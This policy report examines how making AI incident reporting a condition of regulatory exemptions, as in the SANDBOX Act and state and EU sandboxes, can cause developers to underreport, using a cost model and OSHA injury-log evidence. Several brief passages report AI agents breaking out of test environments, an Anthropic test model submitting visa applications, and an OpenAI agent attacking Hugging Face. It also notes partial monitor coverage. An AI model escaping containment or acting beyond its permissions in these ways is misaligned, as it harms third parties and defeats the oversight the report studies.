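# Making AI incident reporting a condition of regulatory exemption without causing underreporting

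## What relief in exchange for reporting is, and where AI developers are offered it

Relief in exchange for reporting is a bargain between a government and a company it regulates. The government suspends a rule, lowers a fine, or promises not to bring a case, and the company agrees to tell the government when things go wrong. Regulators of aviation and industrial pollution have made such bargains for decades, and legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to write them for artificial intelligence (AI).

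AI developers usually learn of a failure before anyone else does, and sometimes nobody else would ever learn of it. A government that wants this information can offer leniency in exchange for it. But a company that receives leniency also has a reason to keep its record clean, and the easiest way to do that is to leave failures out of its reports.

In this report, *regulatory relief* means any exemption, waiver, reduced penalty or promise of non-enforcement that a government grants a developer. The *reporting condition* is the requirement that the developer report incidents in exchange for that relief. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its developer had set, though the exact definition varies by law. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but didn't, because somebody stopped it or it happened to do no harm. *Underreporting*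 is the gap between the events developers should have reported and those they did.

A government might let a company's AI system renew routine prescriptions without a doctor's signature, on the condition that the company reports the system's errors. The relief is the exemption from the signature requirement. If the system renews a drug to which the patient has become allergic, and the patient falls ill, that is an incident. If a pharmacist catches the error at the counter, it is a near miss. If the regulator never hears of the illness, the company may have hidden it, attributed it to something other than the software, or never found out. The regulator's file looks the same in each case, which is one reason underreporting is hard to measure and easy to mistake for safety.

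### Duties, voluntary schemes and conditional relief

Public argument about AI incident reporting tends to run together three arrangements that give a developer quite different reasons to speak.

Under a plain legal duty to report, the legislature requires developers to report certain events and sets a penalty for failing to do so, but offers them nothing in return for reporting. California, New York and Illinois have laws of this kind for the largest AI developers.

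Under a voluntary scheme with protection, nobody has to report, but the law guarantees that a report, or the conduct it describes, will bring no penalty if the reporter meets stated conditions. Lawyers call this guarantee a safe harbour, and the best-known one is in aviation. The main American example in cybersecurity is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Act authorises companies to share signs of cyber threats with one another and with the federal government, and protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing. A law of September 2026 set that protection to expire on 11 December. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and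 other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035.

When relief depends on reporting, the developer receives it at the start, as a waiver or a promise of no fines, and any incident happens later. In a voluntary scheme, a report wins protection that the company did not have before. Under conditional relief, a report can at best preserve what the company already has, and at worst give the regulator grounds for taking it away. Adding a safe harbour borrowed from aviation to an AI waiver therefore changes the incentive to report, even if the wording of the reporting clause stays the same.

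### The SANDBOX Act

The most detailed AI version of this bargain in the United States is the SANDBOX Act, a bill introduced on 10 September 2025 by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. A regulatory sandbox is a programme that lets firms try out a product, often on real customers, with some of the usual rules or penalties suspended. Britain opened one for financial technology in 2016, and Utah opened one for all industries in 2021. More than fifty countries have set them up for financial services, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. Cruz's sandbox would cover AI across the federal government. Congress had not enacted the bill when AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and bills, collected the text in February 2026.

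Under that text, AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), a developer applies to the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In the application, the developer names each federal rule it wants lifted or changed, describes the foreseeable risks of lifting it, and explains how it would reduce them. The Director passes the application to the agencies that enforce those rules. Each agency has 90 days to answer and can ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, the Director may presume that it does not object. If an agency refuses, the developer can appeal to the Director, who may overrule the agency.

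The waiver takes effect only once the developer signs a written agreement, which contains the reporting condition. The developer then has 72 hours to notify the Director and the relevant agencies of any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage, or amounts to an unfair or deceptive trade practice. In return, agencies may not fine the developer, prosecute it or suspend its licence for breaking the rules named in the waiver. Consumers keep their right to sue for actual damages, and the developer can still be prosecuted for any crime that the waiver does not name.

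A waiver lasts two years, and the developer may renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. If the developer breaks the agreement, the Director must give it 30 days to fix the breach, may grant further 30-day extensions, and may then revoke the waiver.

The 72-hour notice does not cover near misses, because only a harm that has already happened or a deceptive practice triggers it. The Director might learn of some near misses later, through the periodic reports that participants must also file. For a two-year waiver, these are due at day 40, at about month 13 and at about month 23. They must identify any unanticipated risks that "have manifested", a phrase vague enough to let developers choose whether to include near misses.

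A more serious defect is that the 72-hour clock starts when the incident "occurs", not when the developer finds out. If a developer learns on a Friday that its system injured someone the Friday before, the deadline passed on Monday and the developer is already in breach. The bill's revocation clause gives it at least 30 days to correct the failure, but the enforcement clause restrains agencies only while the developer complies with the agreement. Read literally, the enforcement clause lets an agency penalise the developer at once for breaking the rule that the waiver had lifted. A developer that reports the injury therefore also reveals that it missed the deadline, and the bill leaves unclear whether a late report even counts as correcting the breach.

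This situation would not be rare. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, describes a series of cases in 2026 in which AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, broke out of their test environments. The companies often disclosed these breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Some companies may have learned of the breakouts late, while others may have known and waited to disclose them. A reporting deadline that runs from the event treats both groups alike, although a penalty could usefully deter only the second. Starting the deadline at discovery would separate them, but it would lead to some argument over when a company "discovered" something.

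Other parts of the bill also affect the decision to report, in ways its drafters may not have intended. Harm alone is not a ground for revocation, so a developer that reports an injury on time keeps its waiver until the end of the term, which is a point in the bill's favour. But reporting a serious incident could put renewal at risk. The Director must grant a renewal unless the developer is in uncorrected breach or "relevant information or circumstances have materially changed", in which case the developer has to file a new or amended application. A serious incident, honestly reported, looks very much like such a change.

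Every year the Director would also send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because participants had been able to operate safely without them, and Congress would consider the list under a fast-track procedure. A developer with a spotless record under its waiver helps build the case for repealing the rule. Repeal is worth far more to the developer than two more years of exemption, and each incident report weakens the case for it.

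Cruz's committee presents the bill as giving developers leeway while "preserving accountability". The bill's four statutory purposes are narrower. They cover AI products and methods, economic opportunity, jobs, and innovation, but not learning what goes wrong. The reporting condition seems to be a safeguard attached to a growth programme rather than something designed to collect information.

### The sandboxes of the European Union, Utah and Texas

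Three other programmes are already law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every member state to set up at least one sandbox in which developers can build and test a system under a plan agreed with a national authority. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, also of 2024, lets a state office sign individual agreements with developers. This programme is separate from the 2021 sandbox, which covers all industries. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also includes a sandbox. The table compares their terms with those of the Cruz bill.

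| Scheme | What the government gives up | What the developer must report, and how fast | What ends the relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act (US bill, not enacted as of February 2026) | Enforcement of the federal rules named in the waiver | Harm to consumers, economic damage or deceptive practices, within 72 hours of the event; periodic reports | Expiry after two years, with up to four renewals; an uncorrected breach of the agreement |
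| EU AI Act sandboxes (in force) | Administrative fines under the Act, for participants who keep to the plan and follow official guidance in good faith | Whatever the plan and terms of participation require; the sandbox article sets no deadline for incidents | Departure from the plan or from good faith; suspension if nothing can effectively reduce a significant risk |
| Utah agreements (law of 2024) | Part of the civil fines, or time to fix a violation before any penalty, as each agreement provides | Whatever the agreement requires | Expiry after 12 months, with one extension, under the law as first enacted |
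| Texas sandbox (in force since January 2026) | Punishment for breaking the state laws named in the waiver, but not the Act's own prohibitions | Quarterly reports on performance, risk reduction and user feedback | Expiry after up to 36 months, with extensions for good cause; removal for undue risk to the public or for breaking laws outside the waiver |

Participants in the European sandbox must still obey the AI Act and remain liable for damage to third parties, but the authorities give up their power to fine them. This relief is smaller than a waiver of the rules, so a developer has less to lose by putting it at risk. The size of the relief matters as much as the wording of the condition, because a company will do more to protect an exemption on which its whole product depends than to protect relief from fines it might never have had to pay.

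Only the Cruz bill contains a fixed deadline for reporting individual incidents. In Utah and the European sandboxes, the duty to report an incident depends on the document that the developer and officials negotiate. They can fit the condition to the product, which helps because a chatbot for teenagers and a system that reads X-rays fail in different ways, and no statute will list them all. But two developers in the same programme may then owe quite different reports, so an outsider who compares their records learns little about which developer is safer. Texas requires quarterly reports on the system's general performance, so a developer could leave an injury in the first week of a quarter unmentioned for almost three months without breaching the rules.

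The grounds for ending relief also differ, and in one respect the existing laws discourage candour more than the Cruz bill would. European authorities can temporarily or permanently suspend a participant when they find a significant risk that cannot be effectively reduced. Texas can remove a participant whose system poses an undue risk to the public. These powers are sensible, but a developer that reveals a hazard it does not know how to fix may lose its place, while one that says nothing keeps its place until someone else notices the hazard.

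### Washington in the autumn of 2026

The federal government acted on AI incident reporting several times between October and December 2026. News accounts differ on who would benefit.

President Donald Trump set up an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his administration's preferred term for the technology. In its first move, in mid-October, its four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for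 settling how the government should handle AI.

Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary and one of the task force's leaders, took on building a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and other problems. The meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan relays from Bloomberg. The October position therefore sounded like a legal duty, but no law backed it. Companies learned that the government would not tolerate delay, but not how it would respond to it, and nobody offered them anything for reporting promptly.

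The task force met again on November 12. A Reuters report of the meeting, carried in The Express Tribune as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), opened with ways to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. Constantin's account, which also draws on Reuters, describes two separate agenda items. In one, Michael described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. In the other, the group discussed legal protection for banks, energy firms and emergency services. EconoTimes adds that these were possible approaches and that the task force adopted no rule or new protection.

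A broader version appeared eleven days later. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push, Tariff Extensions* (2026) summarises a newsletter in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, described the task force's recommendations. In this version, the task force wanted to limit the regulatory liability of companies "affected by AI-driven cyberattacks". It urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, with stronger protection against punitive action for operators of critical infrastructure.

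On 7 December the White House made this an instruction, ordering agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity incidents and reporting, and to take lawful steps to encourage voluntary sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, following Bloomberg, adds that the memo covers incidents that companies have no legal obligation to disclose, and that companies would still have to repair the weaknesses they report. Accounts of the 12 months differ. CSIS describes it as the minimum length of the leniency, and Stan as the time agencies have to encourage companies to share. Stan also writes that the protections of the 2015 sharing law lapsed in January, but the September statute set their expiry for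 11 December.

The relief covers companies that report cyberattacks and security weaknesses, and the task force mainly had operators of critical infrastructure in mind. No account names AI developers as beneficiaries, but a developer that suffers a break-in and reports it would seem to qualify as a company under the wording of late November and December. These documents do not clearly offer relief to a developer whose own model did the damage. When an OpenAI agent attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face was the kind of victim that the recommendations describe, but whether OpenAI would qualify is much less certain. In these accounts, only the October warning and the reporting standards that Michael is preparing directly address a developer in OpenAI's position, and neither comes with a promise of leniency.

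The November and December measures are also a voluntary scheme with protection, as defined above. They lift no rule in advance, so a company that does not report loses no waiver. They are therefore not evidence that the federal government has adopted the bargain in the SANDBOX Act, and the number of reports they attract is not a sound basis for predicting how developers would behave under it.

### Candour or silence

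Suppose the company whose system renews prescriptions has a waiver on the SANDBOX Act's terms. In month 14, the system renews the wrong drug and a patient spends two nights in hospital. The patient recovers, and the hospital blames an old allergy. Only an engineer at the company, reading the logs that afternoon, can see what happened.

If the company reports within 72 hours, it keeps its agreement and its protection from fines, and other developers may avoid the same error. But the patient may sue, and the bill doesn't keep the report out of that lawsuit. The Director may also treat the event as changed information when the waiver comes up for renewal, and the report weakens the case for abolishing the signature rule. If the company doesn't report, it breaks the agreement and, if someone finds out, could lose everything the waiver gave it.

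The same waiver can thus reward a company for reporting incidents or give it a reason to keep quiet about them, and the company can hold the waiver for years without the regulator knowing which effect it has had. What would the government have to write into the condition, and do after it receives a report, to make sure it learns what the engineer discovered?

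## Work out when a developer gains by reporting

The company with the prescription waiver has to weigh what it would lose by reporting an incident against the risk of being penalized and losing the waiver if someone discovers that it didn't.

Let c be the cost of reporting in scrutiny, lawsuits and publicity. Let V be the value of the relief the developer still hopes to enjoy, and q the chance that a report ends it. Let p be the chance that someone discovers a hidden incident, and F the penalty for having hidden it. On average, reporting then costs c + qV and hiding costs p(F + V). The developer gains by reporting if

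c + qV < p(F + V),

which is the same as

c − pF < (p − q)V.

The left-hand side is how much worse off a developer would be from reporting an incident than from hiding it if there were no relief. It is probably positive for most AI incidents, because reporting is certain to cause the developer trouble, while hiding only might. The right-hand side is how much the relief adds to the developer's incentive to report, and whether it is positive or negative depends only on p and q. Making the relief more valuable encourages reporting if concealment is more likely than a report to end the relief (p greater than q), but encourages hiding if a report is more likely to end it (q greater than p).

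### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. The waiver is worth $100 million, the penalty for concealment is $1 million, reporting costs $3 million, and a hidden incident has a one-in-five chance of being discovered. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| Value of relief (V) | Chance that a report ends it (q) | Cost of reporting | Cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
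| 0 | none to lose | 3 | 0.2 | Hiding |
| 100 | 0.05 | 8 | 20.2 | Reporting |
| 100 | 0.3 | 33 | 20.2 | Hiding |

The developer reports the incident if it has a waiver that an honest report hardly endangers, but hides it if it gets no relief. Without relief, reporting costs $2.8 million more than hiding. At q = 0.05, each extra million dollars of relief adds $150,000 to the advantage of reporting, so the relief must be worth more than about $18.7 million for the developer to gain by reporting. Relief from fines alone, as in the European sandboxes, might never reach that threshold.

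At q = 0.3, the waiver makes matters worse than having no waiver. If the penalty F is raised to $20 million and there is no waiver, hiding an incident costs the developer $4 million and reporting it costs $3 million, so the developer reports. With the $100 million waiver, hiding costs $24 million and reporting costs $33 million, so the same developer hides the incident.

With the penalty back at $1 million, protection from lawsuits and publicity would not be enough to get that report. Even if it brought c down to zero, reporting would cost $30 million and hiding $20.2 million. With c unchanged, the government would have to raise the chance of discovery above about 33%, raise the penalty above $65 million, or bring q below about 17%. Lowering q is probably the easiest of these, since it depends on what the regulator promises and how it then treats honest reports. But the developer acts on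 its own estimate of q, so even a regulator that would never withdraw relief over an honest report won't get more reports until developers believe that.

Under the SANDBOX Act, harm alone is no ground for revoking a waiver, but a report can still endanger the renewals a developer hopes for, which are part of V. Suppose the ten months left on the prescription waiver are worth $10 million and the later renewals $90 million, and that a report creates a one-in-three chance of losing the renewals. The report then costs the company an expected $30 million, the same as if q were 0.3, even though the waiver is safe until its last day. If the company also hopes that Congress will repeal the signature rule, it has even more to lose.

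The inequality also assumes that a developer caught hiding an incident always loses its waiver. But the Cruz bill allows at least 30 days to correct a breach before revocation, and a regulator might be reluctant to shut down a popular product. If developers caught hiding incidents lost their waivers only one time in five, hiding would cost $4.2 million instead of $20.2 million, and the developer would hide the incident even at q = 0.05.

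Existing proposals for AI incident reporting would change the same quantities. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's summary of a paper led by Noam Kolt, suggests anonymised reports and liability safe harbours, which both lower c, and legal sanctions for misreporting, which raise F. Its most interesting idea is a bond that developers would pay before joining a reporting scheme and get back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. The bond works like V, except that an honest report does not put it at risk. With q at zero and the other figures unchanged, a bond of just over $14 million would be enough to make reporting pay.

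### What the theory of self-reporting proves

Without relief, the condition reduces to c < pF, a comparison economists have studied for decades. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) builds a general theory of law enforcement on it. In the model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act that benefits them. An authority examines some of them at random and punishes those it finds guilty. Anyone who reports their own act pays a smaller, certain sanction and avoids examination. A guilty person therefore reports if the certain sanction is no larger than the full sanction multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

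Suppose the full sanction is $10 million and the authority catches one offender in five. If it charges those who confess $2 million, the act costs an offender $2 million on average with or without a confession, so the same people commit it as before. But the authority no longer has to examine those who confess. Kaplow and Shavell prove that for any scheme of random examination without self-reporting, there is one with self-reporting that produces the same behaviour at a lower enforcement cost. The proof also covers accidents, as when a firm takes precautions against discharging pollutants and reports a discharge if one happens. An AI developer's position is closer to this case. The saving can disappear if reports are expensive to process.

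This result is a reason not to make reporting free, because whatever a developer pays after an honest report also gives it a reason to prevent the incident. Kaplow and Shavell would set that payment at, or just below, the expected cost of hiding. In the example at q = 0.05, reporting costs $8 million and hiding costs $20.2 million, so the regulator could demand up to about $12 million more, in repairs to the system or compensation for patients, and still get the report. A real regulator would not know p so precisely and should leave a wide margin, but it can still choose something between punishing a report heavily and forgiving everything. State laws on environmental self-audits suggest that the degree of forgiveness matters. Guerrero and Innes found that limited protections tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity raised it.

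The theory assumes that offenders know what they have done and what they risk, and that the government sets the penalty for those who report. These assumptions may not hold for an AI developer, because much of what it could lose by reporting an incident depends on courts, customers and newspapers. Kaplow and Shavell observe that many real offenders stay silent, and they offer plausible explanations. The reduction in penalty for reporting may be too small. Some people underestimate the risk or do not realise that they have broken a rule, and others have good reason to think that nobody will catch them.

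The last of these is the biggest problem for an AI regulator, because the chance of discovery varies so much between failures. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, shows that when some violators are likelier to get caught than others, even the best scheme draws reports only from those whose risk of being caught is high enough. In the example at q = 0.05, the developer reports any incident with more than about an 8% chance of discovery and hides the rest. It would probably report an overdose that puts someone in an emergency room and hide a slight, consistent error in dosing thousands of patients, none of whom connects a headache with the software. The regulator's file would then contain mostly incidents that it had a fair chance of hearing about anyway.

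Public companies' filings to investors show a similar pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities disclosures of the companies involved. The filings covered system failures far more often than harms to society, and the results suggest that disclosure catches up only where someone can hold the company to account. These filings warn investors about risks to the company, so they are an imperfect stand-in for reports to a safety regulator, but the pattern is consistent with companies disclosing where p is high.

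Reports have value beyond the savings on enforcement. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, starts from the fact that firms that do not report clean up only if an authority catches them. Delay in fixing an AI system can do serious harm, since the same model may be making the same mistake for every other customer. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, adds that offenders who report themselves do not spend money on avoiding detection. An AI developer trying to avoid detection might delete logs early or have its lawyers conduct every conversation about a failure. Both steps lower p, the chance of discovery, so a regulator that assumes p is fixed will overestimate how many reports it will receive.

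None of these models contains V, because the offender holds no continuing privilege that a report could end. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford 2008) comes closest, since in its model a disclosure changes how often inspectors come back. The regulator keeps a good list and a target list of facilities. In the paper's numerical illustration, inspectors visit 5% of the good list and 25% of the target list in each period. A facility on the target list that passes an inspection has a one-in-five chance of moving to the good list, while one that discloses an accidental spill has a four-in-five chance. Facilities on the target list respond by auditing themselves more, cleaning up more and disclosing more.

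In Stafford's model, facilities on the good list have nothing to gain by disclosing. If looking for spills is cheap enough, they find them, clean them up and say nothing, because inspectors cannot detect a spill after the clean-up. An AI developer with a waiver is in much the same position. It already has the favourable treatment, and it can patch its AI model the same day. The patch leaves less evidence to find, but p stays above zero, unlike in Stafford's model, because the patient's hospital record remains.

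Stafford also found that an easy route back to the good list can lead some facilities to stop paying for pollution controls while they are on the list, because a later disclosure can restore their standing. This happens only over a fairly narrow range of costs, though Stafford points out that nobody knows how many real facilities fall within it. If an AI regulator rewarded developers just for filing reports, they might similarly report accidental faults promptly while neglecting precautions that no report covers.

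### Whether to look for incidents at all

The analysis so far assumes that the developer knows about the incident. In the prescription case an engineer read the logs that afternoon, but the company could have kept no logs or left them unread. Developers choose how closely to monitor their systems, and even leading developers do not check everything. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported cases of misbehaviour by its AI systems.

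Suppose that monitoring costs $1 million for each incident it finds, and that outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of discovering an incident that nobody at the company noticed. If the law punishes only knowing concealment, not looking for incidents costs the company nothing. Looking costs $9 million per incident found, made up of $1 million for monitoring and $8 million for the resulting report at q = 0.05. A company that finds an incident would rather report it than hide it, but would prefer not to have found it. If the regulator treated a failure to look like concealment, not looking would cost a tenth of $101 million, or $10.1 million, so looking would be cheaper. If the chance of outside discovery fell to one in twenty, not looking would be cheaper again.

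Developers have their own reasons to look for failures, since a faulty product loses customers. But those reasons are weakest for failures that customers cannot see, which a regulator is also least likely to hear about from anyone else.

Counting the reporting deadline from when a developer discovers an incident would fix the Cruz bill's defect, but it would also give the developer a reason to delay discovering it. A law that sets the deadline this way therefore also needs to require developers to look for incidents.

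Environmental regulators faced this problem in the 1990s. The Coors Brewing Company paid for a costly review of its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. Coors disclosed the violations, which the state would never have known about otherwise, and the state used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to introduce a theory of why firms do too little to look for their own violations.

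In their model, a firm doesn't know what harm it is causing until it investigates, so it can't fix the harm before then. Investigating leaves documents and witnesses, which make the regulator more likely to find the harm too. The regulator sets the fine so that a firm that has investigated expects to pay exactly the value of the harm, which gives it the right incentive to fix the problem. But that fine discourages firms from investigating in the first place. A firm that investigates is more likely to be fined for harms that are too expensive to fix. And a firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay less than the value of the harm, because it is less likely to get caught, so finding and fixing the problem saves it less than it saves everyone else.

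Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic remedy is to impose larger fines on firms that don't investigate. Suppose a firm has a 30% chance of getting caught if it investigates and a 15% chance if it doesn't. For a harm of $3 million, the fine would be $10 million if the firm investigated and $20 million if it didn't. The firm expects to pay $3 million either way, so investigating no longer raises its expected fine.

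A regulator can rarely see how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest relying on signs it can see, such as how the violation came to light. With the same 30% and 15% chances, they suppose that incriminating internal documents play a part in 70% of the cases against firms that investigated and 20% of the cases against firms that did not. The regulator can then set the fine at four-thirds of the harm when such documents played a part and eight times the harm when they did not. Both kinds of firm again expect to pay the value of the harm. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its equations balance only at four-thirds.) Applied to AI, this would mean penalizing a developer less when its own monitoring records helped to prove the case against it. Prosecutors tend to do the opposite, because such records show what the company knew.

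Another sign is whether the firm would have fixed the harm if it had known. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a rule they call "inverse negligence", which adds a fine for such harms to punish the firm for its ignorance. The prescription error could qualify, since checking a new allergy against a repeat order is presumably cheap and any company that noticed the fault would correct it. For subtler failures, the regulator would have to know what a repair costs, which even the developer may not know for a large AI model.

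A third approach treats a firm's report as proof that it looked for problems, since a firm cannot give verifiable details of a problem it has not found. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that reducing penalties for disclosed violations works if reports are truthful, but they doubt that reports would be, because a firm might disclose minor violations to draw attention away from serious ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a version of this approach, with reduced penalties or immunity for AI companies that find problems through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them, except in serious or bad-faith cases. Requiring a systematic audit partly addresses Pfaff and Sanchirico's doubt, provided someone outside the company checks the audit.

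Monitoring effort is easier to verify for AI than for beer vapour. The agreement can specify what share of a system's activity the developer must monitor, and a regulator can check this, at least in part, from computer records. That share still measures only effort, though, and a monitor that covers every prescription may be bad at spotting errors.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality covers one incident at a time, but a developer that has already hidden several has less to lose by hiding another. Suppose a new manager takes over the prescription service at q = 0.05 and learns that the previous manager hid eight incidents. If each has an independent one-in-five chance of coming to light, the waiver has only about a 17% chance of surviving, and its expected value has fallen from $100 million to about $17 million. That is below the $18.7 million needed to make reporting worthwhile,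 so the new manager hides the ninth incident too.

Reputation affects both c and F. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) observes that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress-test results or vulnerabilities that point to inadequate safeguards. But customers may more readily forgive a fault that a company announced than one it covered up, and if they do, F is far larger than any fine. How the two effects compare probably depends on the product. A hospital buying prescription software may value a supplier's candour, while someone choosing a chatbot may remember only that the product had a fault.

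Staff who leak raise p. Every engineer who knows about the incident might tell a journalist, so p depends partly on how many people the company tells. The company can lower p by telling fewer people, but that also makes the fault harder to repair.

Public reports can also affect what a developer's rivals do. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory with verified evidence that its system is dangerous. A public warning helps others defend themselves, but a competitor may infer from it that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own research. Laboratories with the largest leads have the most to lose from this and stay silent more often. Rewarding reports produces more warnings but also makes the competitor more likely to speed up after each one. Over part of the range that Ding studies, doubling the benefit of reporting quadruples the chance that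 the competitor speeds up. Ding's warnings concern dangerous capabilities, not everyday errors, so a report of a wrong prescription is unlikely to have this effect. But for the most advanced developers, tying a valuable waiver to public reports could speed up rivals, which the inequality doesn't account for. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel alongside the public one can reduce this effect.

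The largest omission is that a company does not decide as one person. Han (2015), in *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, separates an employer from an employee who may benefit from an act that harms both the employer and society, and asks what sanctions each should face after a confession. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, which also considers the punishment of executives, describes how the probability of a crime first falls and then rises as the authorities become more lenient towards companies that report themselves.

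The waiver's value goes to the prescription company's shareholders. The engineer who found the error may fear blame for it, and the manager who decides whether to pass it on may have a bonus that depends on renewing the waiver in ten months. If the manager expects to change jobs before anyone outside discovers the error, p is close to zero for the manager, whatever it is for the company. A more valuable waiver would then only give the manager more reason to keep quiet.

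## Decide whether relief depends on filing reports or on having few incidents

The manager's bonus at the prescription company depends on renewing the waiver. The agreement could make renewal depend on reporting every incident on time, or on having few incidents, say no more than five patients harmed by wrongly renewed prescriptions in a two-year term. An agency might well include both conditions, since both sound like safety measures. But if a sixth patient is harmed, the manager has a reason to hide the case that the first condition requires the company to report, because reporting it would break the second condition and put the bonus at risk.

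Reporting the sixth incident keeps the waiver under the first condition but is certain to end it under the second. The second condition therefore sets q to 1 in the inequality above, so relief can never add to the incentive to report that incident. It also weakens the incentive to report the first five, because each report uses up part of an allowance that the company may need later.

A limit on incidents has some merit, because the government wants fewer injured patients and a company can meet the limit honestly by making better software. But the company also counts the incidents, and leaving one out is usually cheaper than preventing it.

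A reporting condition can turn into a limit on incidents without anyone amending it. Suppose two companies hold prescription waivers. One has 40 incidents in a term and reports 36. The other has 100 and reports 20. An official who sees only the reports, and who has a legislator asking about patient safety, will find it easier to renew the second company's waiver. Once developers notice, they will treat a low number of reports as the real condition, whatever the agreement says. This could happen under the Cruz bill, because a series of reports could count as changed circumstances when a waiver comes up for renewal.

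### Injury logs that kept inspectors out

In the 1980s, American workplace inspectors skipped full inspections of factories that had recorded relatively few injuries. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety law, requires employers to log work injuries that need more than first aid. From late 1981, an inspector who arrived at a factory for a scheduled safety inspection used the log to calculate how many injuries per 100 full-time workers had led to lost or restricted workdays. If the rate was below the average for all manufacturing, the inspector left without looking at the factory floor. About half of OSHA's scheduled safety inspections ended this way in fiscal year 1984, according to GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1988), a report by the audit office of Congress.

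Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries in Manufacturing*, studied how this affected the injury figures that employers reported to the government between 1979 and 1985. They used 3,059 plants that OSHA had not inspected. This let them separate the effect of knowing that an inspector might come and read the log from the direct effects of an inspection on a plant's machinery or bookkeeping.

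OSHA aimed these inspections at high-hazard industries, so low-hazard plants had little to gain from reporting a lower injury rate. Some states that ran their own safety programmes had also declined to adopt the procedure. Ruser and Smith could therefore compare the change in reported injury rates after 1981 at plants the procedure could reach with the change at low-hazard plants and at similar plants in the states without it. In a hypothetical case where rates fell by 10% in the first group and by 3% in the others, a recession or a general improvement in safety might explain the 3% fall but not the additional 7 percentage points.

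They made the comparison with four statistical models. Other things being equal, reported rates fell by 5 to 14 percent at the plants that could be subject to the check. GAO's account of the study gives the upper figure as 7 percent.

The design separates the procedure's effect from national trends better than it distinguishes fewer injuries from fewer reports. A plant could get below the average by putting guards on its machines or by leaving injuries out of the log, and the data contained only what employers reported. According to GAO, Ruser and Smith acknowledged that some of the drop might reflect fewer injuries, because the procedure may have made plants pay more attention to safety.

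The comparison between states is also weak because the states chose whether to use the procedure. Of 22 state programmes that GAO surveyed, 13 had decided against it, and four officials said that it encouraged underreporting. States that distrusted employers' logs may have differed from the rest in other ways. CLEAR's *Research Synthesis*, a Labor Department review of 27 studies of OSHA enforcement, rated the study's causal evidence as low because the study did not show that the groups would have followed the same trend without the procedure.

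Other evidence makes deliberate omission more plausible, but does not show how much of the fall it explains. In 1987 federal officials rebuilt the injury logs of about 200 factories in Massachusetts and Missouri from medical records, compensation claims and interviews with workers. GAO's analysis found that the original logs had missed about a quarter of the injuries that led to lost workdays. At 9 percent of the factories, the omissions were wilful, lowered the injury rate significantly, or brought it below the average, low enough to keep inspectors out. Many of the other errors looked innocent. More than a third of the employers had logged injuries that they did not need to log, which would not have helped them avoid an inspection.

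The logs were also a poor guide to danger. From January 1986, OSHA fully inspected every tenth factory on its list, whatever the log showed. GAO reviewed 148 of these inspections and found 50 factories with below-average injury rates, which inspectors would previously have skipped. Thirty of the 50 had at least one serious violation. They averaged 2.1 serious violations each, compared with 3.5 at factories with above-average rates, so the injury rate was some indication of safety, but not enough to justify skipping an inspection. In March 1988, OSHA told its inspectors to walk through the hazardous areas of every site they visited.

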